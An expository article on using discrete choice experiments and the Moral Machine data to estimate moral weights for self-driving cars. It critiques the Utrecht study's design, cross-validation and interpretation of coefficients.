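In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between two or more complete options, each with a stated level on every attribute, instead of rating the attributes themselves. The researcher then estimates the weights that best explain their choices. This avoids two weaknesses of ratings, because respondents give something up with every choice and every level has a definite meaning. But the weights are now estimates from a statistical model, and a poor set of questions can make them unreliable in ways that are hard to see from the results.

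### How choices become coefficients

The standard model is the multinomial logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each option has a utility V, the sum of one coefficient for each of its levels. Random noise disturbs the utilities, and the person picks whichever option then comes out highest. Under the model's assumptions about the noise, the probability of choosing option i is

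P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ)

with the sum running over all the options on offer. When there are two, only the gap between their utilities matters. A gap of 0 is a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that 73 percent choose the better option, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent.

To find the coefficients, a computer searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 people choose between a legal manoeuvre and one that runs a red light but is otherwise identical, and 75 choose the legal one. If p is the model's probability of the legal choice, the log-likelihood of the answers is

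75 · ln(p) + 25 · ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.75. That corresponds to a utility gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, so running a red light gets a coefficient of −1.10 relative to obeying the law. Real experiments vary many attributes at once, and the computer adjusts all the coefficients together.

Each coefficient combines the weight wᵢ and the score uᵢ from the weighted sum, so the levels need not be evenly spaced. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between levels are meaningful. Every option has exactly one level of legality, so adding 5 to all four legality coefficients raises both options equally and leaves the choice between them unchanged. The size of a coefficient also depends on how noisy the answers are. If a second group cared just as much about red lights but answered carelessly and split 60 to 40, the coefficient would be −0.41 instead of −1.10. Comparing ratios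 within one model is therefore safer than comparing raw coefficients from two models.

The researcher must also decide which options to show. Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 possible options and more than eight million pairs, and a respondent will answer perhaps two dozen. Older designs are orthogonal, meaning that each attribute varies independently of the others. That suits linear models, but Bliemer, Rose and Hensher explain in *Efficient stated choice experiments for estimating nested logit models* that the precision of a logit model's estimates also depends on the choice probabilities. A pair in which everybody picks the same option gives little information about the size of the weights. To make an efficient design, researchers guess the coefficients and look for the pairs that should estimate them most precisely. The usual measure is D-error, which combines the variances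 and covariances of all the estimates into one number. A lower D-error is better, but the documentation of cbcTools, a software package for designing such surveys, warns against comparing D-errors across different experiments.

### The Utrecht choice experiment

For their December 2025 choice experiment, Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 80 percent of them aged 18 to 24, and kept the answers of the 87 who passed the attention checks. The experiment used six attributes with four levels each: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm. The team describes the first five as the most relevant in its earlier work, but the list leaves out perceived vulnerability, which came third in both conditions of the rating study.

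A design program produced 30 choice sets, 12 critical and 18 non-critical. Each participant answered 24 of them, selected at random, which gave 837 critical and 1,251 non-critical choices. Every set described two actions in words and added a third option, in which the car took no action. Hardly anyone chose the third option, and the analysis treats it as a refusal to choose.

The main experiment never paired an option involving a severe injury or a death with one involving a minor injury or none, because the team expected physical harm to outweigh everything else in such a pair. The goal function handles these pairs with its two-stage rule. The first stage selects the less harmful option outright, and the second uses the weighted sum to decide between options in the same harm group. The first stage is based on a pilot study with ten people, and the main experiment could not test it because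 it included no pairs to which that stage applies.

The next table gives the coefficients as differences from the mildest level that participants saw.

| Attribute | Levels, in order of severity | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | death instead of severe injury (critical); minor injury instead of none (non-critical) | −1.15 | −1.12 |
| Psychological harm | severe trauma instead of moderate distress (critical); low, moderate, severe instead of none (non-critical) | −0.55 | −0.21, −0.55, −2.01 |
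| Moral responsibility of the victim | partly responsible, not responsible, pushed by someone or something else | −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | −0.11, −0.49, −0.68 |
| Fair innings | aged 50–70, aged 20–49, child, instead of over 80 | −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | +0.19, −0.15, −0.32 |
| Legality | minor, moderate, severe breach | −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | −0.60, −0.67, −1.01 |
| Environmental harm | low, moderate, high | +0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | +0.02, −0.20, −0.66 |

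Gros and colleagues publish the numbers with other zero points, which leads them to some wrong conclusions. Measured from minimal impact, the penalty for high environmental impact is nearly the same in non-critical scenarios (0.66) as in critical ones (0.60). They conclude that people punish it more when lives are not at stake because they compare the published scores, −1.00 and −0.60, although minimal impact already scores −0.34 in the non-critical model and 0 in the critical one.

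The critical coefficients can predict a choice between two deaths. Both options are legal and do minimal environmental harm. Option A causes moderate distress and kills a partly responsible person over 80. Option B causes severe trauma and kills a child who is fully responsible because they ran into the road without looking.

- A: 0 for moderate distress, −1.40 for partial responsibility, 0 for a fully lived life, total −1.40
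- B: −0.55 for severe trauma, 0 for full responsibility, −1.30 for a child, total −1.85

The gap is 0.45, so without the constants for an option's position on the screen, the model predicts that about 61 percent of people choose A. With them, it predicts 68 percent if A comes first and 54 percent if A comes second. A goal function would pick A every time. The child's coefficient alone has a standard error of 0.66, larger than the whole gap.

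Other predictions are hard to believe. Suppose one action severely injures a pedestrian and takes the car briefly into a bus lane, while the other kills the pedestrian but stays within the law, and everything else is equal. The penalty for causing death instead of severe injury is 1.15, and the penalty for the minor infraction is 1.71. The function therefore ranks the lawful but fatal action higher, and the harm rule does not change this because it puts severe injury and death in the same group. All the participants said that physical harm should always count, so they are very unlikely to hold this view. A car programmed with the published coefficients would nevertheless behave this way.

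### Too few dilemmas for the number of coefficients

The most likely cause is that there were too few choice sets. In the critical model, 15 unknowns affect the choice between A and B: one difference between levels for each of physical and psychological harm, three for each of the other four attributes, and a constant for position. But there were only 12 critical choice sets, and each yields a single split between A and B, however many people answer it, so there are only 12 equations to determine the 15 unknowns.

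Only the "no choice" answers can determine the rest. They made up 3.4 percent of the total, or roughly 30 of the 837 critical choices if they were evenly spread, so part of the critical table depends on very few answers. The non-critical model has 17 unknowns and 18 choice sets, which is barely enough. Adding dilemmas, rather than participants, would have fixed both problems.

The shortage would also help to explain why several penalties do not rise with severity. A minor infraction has a larger penalty than a moderate one (1.71 against 1.24), a victim aged 20 to 49 is weighted more heavily than a child, and low environmental damage is penalized less than minimal damage. Sampling error may account for some of these reversals, but when each level appears in only a few choice sets, the peculiarities of a single dilemma also affect the coefficients. The non-critical penalties, which are estimated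 from more dilemmas, follow severity more closely, with the legality penalty rising steadily from 0.60 to 1.01.

The published standard errors are probably also too small. A plain multinomial logit treats the 837 choices as independent, but 87 people made about ten choices each, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

### What the cross-validation tested

Gros and colleagues tested their models by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 2,088 choices into five parts and predicting the choices in each part with models fitted to the other four. Leaving out the "no choice" answers, the models predicted 63.8 percent of choices correctly on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 percent across the five parts. Chance would almost never produce an average that high over about 2,000 predictions, so the attributes capture something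 systematic in how these people chose.

The team also concludes that the model "produced stable attribute weights across folds". The paper doesn't support this, because it reports the accuracy in each fold but not the weights. Accuracy can hold steady while the weights change a good deal, especially if a rise in one coefficient can offset a fall in another. The fitting procedure converged in three or four steps, but that isn't evidence of stability either. The log-likelihood of this kind of model has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, so the search usually reaches the top quickly, even when the top is so flat that very different weights fit almost equally well.

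The published coefficients come from the full models, which have 23 and 25 parameters, not from the reduced models that were cross-validated. In the full versions, 13 pairs of estimates in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one had correlations stronger than 0.8, so the team dropped or merged levels until each model had about 14 parameters. The team reports that the coefficients of the reduced models all had the expected signs, but does not list them. One of the levels it dropped or merged was the moderate infraction, one of the two levels in the awkward reversal in legality. The team also chose what to cut by looking at all the data, including the parts it later used for testing, which would slightly inflate the measured accuracy.

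How the team divided the data matters even more. The folds contain 417 or 418 choices, and neither number is a multiple of 24, so the split ran through individual people's answers. The same participants and the same 30 dilemmas therefore appeared in both the training and test data. A list of the majority answer to each dilemma could do at least as well on this test without using any weights. A car needs a function that works for dilemmas no survey contained, which can be tested by holding back whole choice sets and predicting them from the others.

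Participants disagreed with one another, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the best single prediction for each dilemma could therefore match only about three quarters of the answers, which makes the figure of 63.8 percent less disappointing.

By contrast, the measures of fit make the models look better than they are. Gros and colleagues report a rho-squared of 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one, and call the fit strong. Rho-squared is the share by which a model improves the log-likelihood over a baseline, which here gives each of the three options a one-in-three chance. A model based only on the 3.4 percent rate at which people refuse to choose, with A and B otherwise equally likely, would already score about 0.25. More than half of the reported fit therefore reflects the low refusal rate rather than moral preferences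 between A and B.

The questionnaire repeated a choice set to measure directly how much of the remaining error came from inconsistent answers, but the paper doesn't report the result. Instead, the team cites how often participants switched between the first and second option from one question to the next, which was 56 percent. Someone clicking at random would switch about half the time, so this figure rules out little beyond people always pressing the same button. Accuracy fell only from 70.1 percent on the early questions to 69.1 percent on the late ones, which suggests that people did not tire. Some participants admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again, and measuring how often that happens requires studies that give people the same dilemmas twice.

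### Correlated estimates are not moral links

The correlations that Gros and colleagues report between their coefficients are correlations between estimation errors. They measure how strongly an error in one coefficient would tend to accompany an error in another, and they depend heavily on which levels the design combined. Gros and colleagues interpret them instead as showing how participants think about morality. For example, the estimates for severe trauma and full responsibility correlate at 0.87 in the critical model, and they suggest that participants saw the two as jointly adding to the gravity of a case.

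Suppose that whenever one option contains a victim whom somebody pushed, the other contains moderate environmental damage, and vice versa. Participants' choices then show which of these they dislike more, but not how much they dislike either. If the estimate for one is too high, the estimate for the other must be too high as well, so the two estimates correlate positively even if no participant connected them. In the critical model, these two levels have a correlation of 0.76. The team finds this puzzling and says it may be an artefact of the design. That doubt applies equally to the correlations that seem to make moral sense.

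Levels of the same attribute also tend to correlate because the model measures them against the same baseline. An error in the legal baseline shifts the estimates for minor, moderate and severe infractions together. That can produce the 0.93 correlation between moderate and severe infractions, which the team takes as a sign that participants mentally grouped legal breaches.

Real links between moral considerations would show up in interaction terms or in correlations between people's weights. If responsibility matters less when the victim is a child, as some participants said, adding an interaction term for the two should improve the predictions. A mixed logit, which lets the weights vary from person to person, can estimate whether people who care about the law also care about the environment. The team suggests both kinds of model for future work, but either would need far more than 30 choice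 sets.

### Stated and chosen priorities

After the choices, participants said which attributes a car should always take into account and which it should never consider.

| Attribute | Always | Never | Largest penalty, critical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 100% | not reported | 1.15 |
| Psychological harm | 21% | not reported | 0.55 |
| Moral responsibility | 15% | 8% | 1.89 |
| Legality | 13% | 21% | 1.87 |
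| Fair innings | 10% | 12% | 1.77 |
| Environmental harm | 9% | 23% | 0.60 |

Gros and colleagues draw attention to fair innings, the attribute that favours the young. Only a tenth of participants said that it should always count, and many felt uneasy about it. Yet replacing a victim over 80 with one aged 20 to 49 lowered an option's appeal more than replacing a severe injury with a death did. The team sees a gap between participants' stated principles and their practical choices. By the same reasoning, the gap is at least as wide for legality, which a fifth of participants wanted to exclude altogether.

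Some of this gap comes from the design. When both options kill someone, participants cannot choose based on physical harm and have to use whatever else differs. A person may use age to break a tie between two deaths and still believe that it should not "always" count. The design similarly explains the small penalties for harm, since the critical scenarios covered only the step from severe injury to death.

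Pooling the answers could explain more of the apparent contradiction. A model with one set of weights for everyone cannot distinguish a mild preference for the young in most participants from a strong one in a few. The tenth who endorsed the principle may account for much of the coefficient, in which case few people contradicted themselves. To find out, the team would have to compare each person's choices with their stated view. The age effect is also much weaker in the better-supported non-critical model, where a child counts for only 0.32 more than someone over 80.

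Still, participants were uneasy. Some said they would let a person over 80 die to spare a child a lifetime of post-traumatic stress, while others doubted that anyone could apply such judgements consistently. If people's stated views conflict with their forced choices, the experiment alone gives a legislator no reason to prefer the choices.

### Taboo trade-offs

Many people object, at any exchange rate, to some trades that a weighted sum allows. In 1997 Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock described these as taboo trade-offs, in which someone gives up a sacred value, such as a life, for a secular one, such as money. The taboo doesn't apply to the reverse, spending money to save a life. A trade-off between one life and another is classed as tragic rather than taboo.

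Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, were the first to build this into a choice model. They add a penalty to the weighted sum:

V = Σₘ βₘ · xₘ + τ · I

Here xₘ is the change in attribute m and βₘ is its coefficient. I equals 1 if the option worsens a sacred attribute while improving a secular one, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative, and it is the same whether the option results in one death or a hundred.

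The team asked 99 Dutch car commuters whether they supported a national road scheme that would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Each commuter judged all 16 combinations, which gave 1,584 choices. The estimated penalty for taboo trade-offs was −0.44, nearly as large as the effect of the change in travel time. Its standard error was 0.23, so it was significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. The evidence was stronger when the model let the penalty vary between people, but the estimated variation was so wide that the penalty would be positive for about a third of commuters, which would mean they liked taboo trade-offs.

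One result was in the opposite direction. A scheme that cut both tax and travel time but increased injuries and deaths contains every taboo trade-off in the experiment. The standard model predicted 21 percent support for it, but actual support was 29 percent.

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. In one experiment, 708 people in the Netherlands chose between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premium and in the number of patients who would die for lack of cover. Their choices showed a clear penalty for policies that cut premiums at the cost of lives, and including this penalty in the model changed the other weights. In the standard model, people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. With the penalty included, the figure fell to €0.57, plus a flat €20.26 to avoid a penalised policy, because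 the standard model had counted people's dislike of the exchange as part of the value of a life.

That penalty could also arise without a taboo. The policies had only two attributes, so the cheaper one was generally the deadlier one. If people noticed which policy saved more lives but paid little attention to how many, the model would produce the same flat penalty.

In a second experiment, on organ transplants, the average penalty among 691 people was practically zero. When Smeele and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups by their pattern of choices, they found a penalty in only one group, about 16 percent of the sample, and the evidence for it was weak. The sorting also slightly favours the theory, because they set the penalty to zero in any group where it was estimated to be significantly positive.

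*Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organ survey also tested the effect of a "cheap talk" script. The script, which about two thirds of respondents read before the questions, explains that people often overstate what they would pay in imaginary situations and asks them to answer as if the money were real. Among the 651 people in this analysis, those who had not read it would pay €3.72 a month to save 100 lives. The script alone lowered that by €0.93, or a quarter, and the script with a follow-up question lowered it by €1.33, or more than a third. Without the script, religious respondents would pay €6.69 more than others to avoid a taboo trade-off, and with it that gap almost disappeared.

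Taboo trade-offs matter for a car once its goal function includes delay or damage to the vehicle, which the Utrecht choice experiment left out. Omitting the taboo penalty τ from the model could then inflate the harm weight, as it did in the insurance study. But it is unclear whether the car's goal function should include the penalty. Chorus and colleagues point out that people may feel the discomfort only when they make the decision themselves, and much less when a government imposes a policy on them. If τ measures the unpleasantness of choosing, there is no reason to include it in a machine that chooses on everyone's behalf. If it measures a conviction that nobody should trade lives for minutes, it should be included in full. The choices alone cannot show which of these τ measures.

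### Strict priority and other rules of thumb

Some people follow strict priority, also known as a lexicographic rule, instead of trading attributes off against each other. They compare the options on the most important attribute and look at the next one only if there is a tie. A weighted sum can produce the same choices if one step on an attribute outweighs the largest possible difference on all less important attributes combined. With six attributes and four evenly spaced levels, each attribute then needs four times the weight of the next, so the first counts 1,024 times as much as the last.

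A logit model fits such people badly. If everybody always picked the less harmful option, the likelihood would keep rising as the harm coefficient grew, and there would be no finite best estimate. In a mixed population, the fitted weights are a compromise. Suppose half the respondents always minimise harm and the other half always obey the law. Whenever the two rules conflict, respondents split 50 to 50, whether breaking the law would prevent a bruise or a death. A weighted sum instead predicts that more people will break the law as the harm grows, although nobody in this population would change their choice for that reason. Adding a taboo penalty does not solve the problem, because a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty. Smeele and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a comparison with strict-priority models to later work.

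The Utrecht two-stage rule is a strict priority with a single boundary, between minor and severe injury. The preference for a lawful death over a severe injury arises because the function goes back to trading off severity against other factors once both options are above that boundary. Putting death in its own category would prevent this, but then no difference in responsibility or legality could ever justify choosing a death over a severe injury. The experiment includes pairs that set severe injury against death, so the data could at least show how often participants chose the death.

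Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn such rules from 55 people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that people simplify this task. Some use thresholds, for example caring whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Others tally the features and pick the patient who is ahead on more of them.

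The proposed model works in two steps. It first converts each feature into a score with a curve hᵢ, which can be flat, stepped or sloping, and then combines the scores:

P(choose patient 1) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(patient 1) − hᵢ(patient 2)] )

where σ turns a gap in total score into a probability, as in the logit. If every hᵢ is a straight line, the result is an ordinary logit model. The Utrecht model, which has a separate number for each level, can already represent thresholds. What it lacks is the team's further extension, in which the curve for one feature depends on the value of another.

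Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. On choices held back for testing, their model and the ordinary logit both averaged 90 percent accuracy in the first of two studies, and 90 and 89 percent respectively in the second. The choices involved kidney patients described by four or five features rather than road accidents, but accuracy this high for individuals suggests that much of the error in the Utrecht model comes from fitting one set of weights to people who disagree. Because the two models performed almost equally well, accuracy also reveals little about whether a person adds up weights or follows a rule. When the team simulated decision-makers who followed rules, the logit still reached 85 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for the new model.

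However, the form of the model can matter a great deal in individual cases. For one participant, the new model showed that the years of life a transplant would add counted only if the patient had no dependents, and that a first dependent mattered far more than a second. The logit was almost as accurate for this person, at 76 percent against 78, but captured neither pattern. An allocation system built on the logit would count extra years of life for every patient, even though this participant disregarded them for patients with dependents.

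## The Moral Machine, an open online survey with millions of answers

The Utrecht choice experiment had 30 dilemmas, too few to determine its weights. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, could generate about 26 million dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, the largest data set of this kind. Anyone who came across the site could take part, so the participants were not a drawn sample, and the large number of answers does not correct for who chose to give them.

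### Thirteen dilemmas per session

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and it must kill one of two groups. Visitors see the two outcomes as drawings and click on the one they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Everyone in the group the car hits always dies, so the answers give no information about how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one, which the Utrecht goal function needs.

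A session has 13 dilemmas. Six attributes (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) are the focus of two dilemmas each, and the remaining dilemma is entirely random. The software keeps the two groups alike in other ways where it can. In a gender dilemma, for example, a boy is matched with a girl and a male doctor with a female doctor. In a dilemma about number, the larger group is a copy of the smaller one with extra characters. The other three of the survey's nine attributes vary at random in all of these dilemmas: whether the car has to swerve, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

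After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analyze individual differences among the 492,921 people who completed it.

### The average marginal component effect

The team summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which political scientists use to analyse choices between options with many attributes. It is the change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. For age, it is

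AMCE = Σₜ p(t) · [P(saved | young, t) − P(saved | old, t)]

where t is one combination of the other attributes, such as pedestrians crossing legally in the car's path, and p(t) is the share of dilemmas with that combination. Random assignment means that the researchers can estimate this from simple differences in proportions, without assuming anything about how people weigh the attributes.

The effect for age is 0.49. In each age dilemma, either the younger or the older group survives, so their chances add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means that respondents saved the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time. The effect for staying on course is 0.06, so they chose to stay on course about 53 percent of the time. The table lists all nine preferences from strongest to weakest, with the approximate range of the effects across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The last column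 converts that range into the share of dilemmas in which respondents chose the preferred side.

| Preference | Effect, by country | Preferred side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 62–73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
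| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 52–63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

Awad and colleagues propose the top three preferences as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics, although the third conflicts with the German ethics commission's 2017 rule against distinguishing between people by age. They don't propose that a car should apply the list. In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, Awad calls some of the preferences troubling, including the one for people of higher status, and warns that the preferences are not instructions for programmers or regulators.

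### Why an AMCE is not a weight

An engineer who wanted to follow the public exactly still could not put these numbers into a goal function, because they depend on which groups the site set against each other. Almost every age dilemma set a young group against an old one. Suppose instead that half of each group's dilemmas had set it against another group of the same age. In those dilemmas, each side would be spared half the time, whatever people thought about age. The young group's overall chance of survival would fall from 74.5 to about 62 percent, the old group's would rise from 25.5 to about 38 percent, and the effect would halve to about 0.25.

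Awad and colleagues make this point in their supplement. Late in the project they added a few dilemmas between similar groups, which they left out of the main results. If such dilemmas had equal representation, they expect the effects for species, age, gender, fitness and status would halve, those for legality, passengers and swerving would grow, and the effect for number would stay the same. Even with respondents' views unchanged, saving more lives would then overtake saving humans at the top of the ranking, and age would probably fall below legality.

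Like the shares from best-worst scaling, an AMCE mixes how widely people share a preference with how strongly they hold it. Suppose everyone cared only slightly about age but always used it to choose between otherwise equal groups. The effect of age in those dilemmas would be 1, the maximum, even though a small difference in any other attribute would outweigh age.

The effects for number and age also combine different comparisons. The effect for number averages over one to four extra lives, and the effect for age mixes children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. A goal function needs a separate value for each of these differences.

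### Who answered

The site's visitors selected themselves. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, news of the site spread by word of mouth and through the YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye, and the most common age of respondents was 18. Awad and colleagues report that 27 percent of the roughly 586,000 people who gave demographic information were women. Most respondents had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared the oldest and youngest quarters of the respondents, and its "older" group had to start at age 32.

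Awad and colleagues found that none of the six personal characteristics they examined reversed any of the nine preferences they measured. For example, men and women both preferred to save women, but women did so more strongly. They describe individual differences as small and "not essential information for policymakers".

The paper may understate the difference between men and women in their willingness to save women. It gives the difference as "0.06%", but it also describes the effects of all personal characteristics as "below 0.1", which suggests that the figure is a proportion, equal to 6 percentage points. A shift of 6 points in how often people save women changes the AMCE by 0.12, because men's chances fall as women's rise. That is small compared with the effect for age but large compared with the effect for gender, which is between 0 and 0.3 in most countries. But raising women from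 27 to 50 percent of the sample would move the overall gender effect by only about 0.03, so the imbalance between men and women alone is unlikely to have distorted the ranking much.

### Checks on the data and the sample

The team checked whether the questionnaire's design affected the results. The effects were similar for dilemmas at all 13 positions in a session, for outcomes on the left and right of the screen, and on phones and computers. They also held when the team counted only each visitor's first complete session, which excludes repeat sessions and any influence from the feedback shown after each session. People who opened the written description of a dilemma showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, so the published effects may be slightly too small.

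Awad and colleagues checked their sample against census data only for the United States. They sorted American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, then weighted the responses so that each cell matched its share of the population. The site had no respondents in 20 of the cells, but these contain less than 4 percent of the population. After the adjustment, the five strongest effects kept their order and changed little. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest, shifted noticeably.

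This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the American ranking, but it cannot show how people who never visited the site would have answered. The adjustment assumes that, say, a 60-year-old woman who played the Moral Machine thinks like women of the same age, income and education who did not play it. If people interested in driverless cars or online games tend to hold particular moral views, the bias remains within every demographic group. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they would have to repeat the adjustment for each of the other 129 countries.

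They also see no neutral way to combine the countries' answers. Using the raw data gives extra influence to places where the site was popular. Counting every country equally gives Luxembourg as much weight as India, and weighting by population lets a few very populous countries dominate.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries, put them on a common scale and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

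The preferences for the young and for people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern countries also have a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other clusters, and stronger preferences for women and fit people. All three clusters have about the same moderate preference for people who cross legally and about the same weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

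These comparisons are easy to over-interpret because they are relative. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores from the project's website, where the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1.

| Country | Saving more people | Saving the young | Saving higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
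| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Japan's zero marks the weakest national effect for number, which is about 0.4, so Japanese respondents still saved the larger group about 70 percent of the time. For both number and age, the gap between the most extreme countries is roughly the difference between saving the favored group in 70 percent of dilemmas and in 80 percent. Countries disagree more about pets, status and gender.

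The smallest countries' results are also imprecise. A hundred people who play one session each answer about 200 age dilemmas in total, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 on an effect that varies between countries by only about 0.2. Some of the smaller countries may be in the wrong cluster by chance.

As evidence that the differences between countries are real, Awad and colleagues show that they follow known cultural patterns. The more a country differs from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, the more its Moral Machine answers differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). People in countries with a stronger rule of law are harder on pedestrians who cross illegally, and people in more unequal countries favour those of higher status more strongly. These patterns would be hard to explain if the answers were noise, but they are better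 evidence for the differences between countries than for how strong each preference is. If young men everywhere exaggerated some preference by the same amount, the correlations would be just as strong.

### Weights for each person

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the same data to estimate something much closer to goal-function weights. They translated the characters into 18 abstract dimensions, such as female, old, non-human and doctor, so an elderly woman counts as one "old" and one "female" instead of as a separate type of character. Each person i has a weight for every dimension, and the weights predict choices through an additive logit model like the one in the Utrecht experiment.

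A visitor who plays one session gives 13 answers, too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues solve this with a hierarchical model, which assumes that people in the same group, for instance a country, have weights scattered around a shared average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here Σ describes how widely people differ on each dimension and which weights are correlated. The model estimates the group's average, the spread and each person's weights at the same time. It pulls a person's weights more strongly towards the average when their answers are less informative.

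In an invented example, one person's answers alone give a weight on youth of 2.0, with a standard error of 1. Across the group, the weight averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model counts each figure in proportion to one over its variance, here 1 and 4, so its estimate for the person is (1 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.0)/5 = 1.2. After many more sessions, the person's own answers would mostly determine the estimate.

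The team tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 people, drawn from 10,000 who had completed a session. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. The full model's accuracy rose steadily as the groups grew. A version that estimated each person separately did not improve, because it could not learn about one person from another, and versions with one set of weights for everybody did worse than the full model. People took longest to decide on the dilemmas where the model was least certain of the answer. This suggests that the model's weights reflect something about how hard each choice was, although it was given no information about difficulty.

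A regulator could then see whether a moderate weight on youth reflects broad agreement or a wide spread of opinion, which an average does not show. The estimated Σ would also show whether people who care more about babies tend to care more about pregnant women. The Utrecht team tried to infer such links between people's values from its estimation errors.

But the model assumes that weights follow a bell curve, so it would represent two opposed camps as one group with a wide spread. Each individual estimate, based on 13 answers, is largely the group's average, which still describes only the website's visitors. The team also did not say how to combine the individual weights, a problem that *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had tackled with votes simulated from the same data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that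 such weights measure what people prefer, which is not necessarily what is right.

### Reanalyses and other samples

Kim and colleagues' weights are additive, and the data set is large enough to test that assumption. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, trained a neural network on the 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The network could find any pattern in the attributes, so its accuracy served as a target for simpler models. Wherever its predictions differed greatly from a simple model's, the team looked for a missing moral principle and added it to the simple model.

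| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character only | 71.9% |
| Both, added together | 75.6% |
| The same, plus rules for contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| The same, plus further contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The plain sum's accuracy is within 1.2 percentage points of the neural network's, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use a plain sum. Knowing the overall split of answers to every dilemma would give only 80.4 percent accuracy, and that figure is slightly too high because the team calculated it on the same answers it was predicting.

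However, the remaining errors are not spread evenly. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill a person who is crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that is crossing legally. About 30 percent of respondents chose to kill the person. The additive model predicted 70 percent, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the extra value it gave a human over an animal, so a car with those weights would kill the person. Agrawal and colleagues fixed this with a rule that favours humans over animals in all circumstances, much like the priority rule for severe harm in the Utrecht function.

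They then tested three of the patterns they had found in preregistered experiments with new participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. All three largely held up:

- Participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other people.
- They were lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone, but less so when an adult was with them.
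- When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

The second result matches what some Utrecht participants said, that responsibility counts for less when the victim is a child. Two samples and two methods point to the same interaction, which is a good reason to include it in a goal function.

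The reanalysis also found strange data. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 answers favored killing four people to save a dog and three cats, compared with between 11 and 26 percent in 44 similar dilemmas. Sampling error cannot explain so large a gap, but a prankster or a script answering repeatedly might. Such cases hardly affect an average over millions of answers, but they could mislead anyone who studies particular dilemmas.

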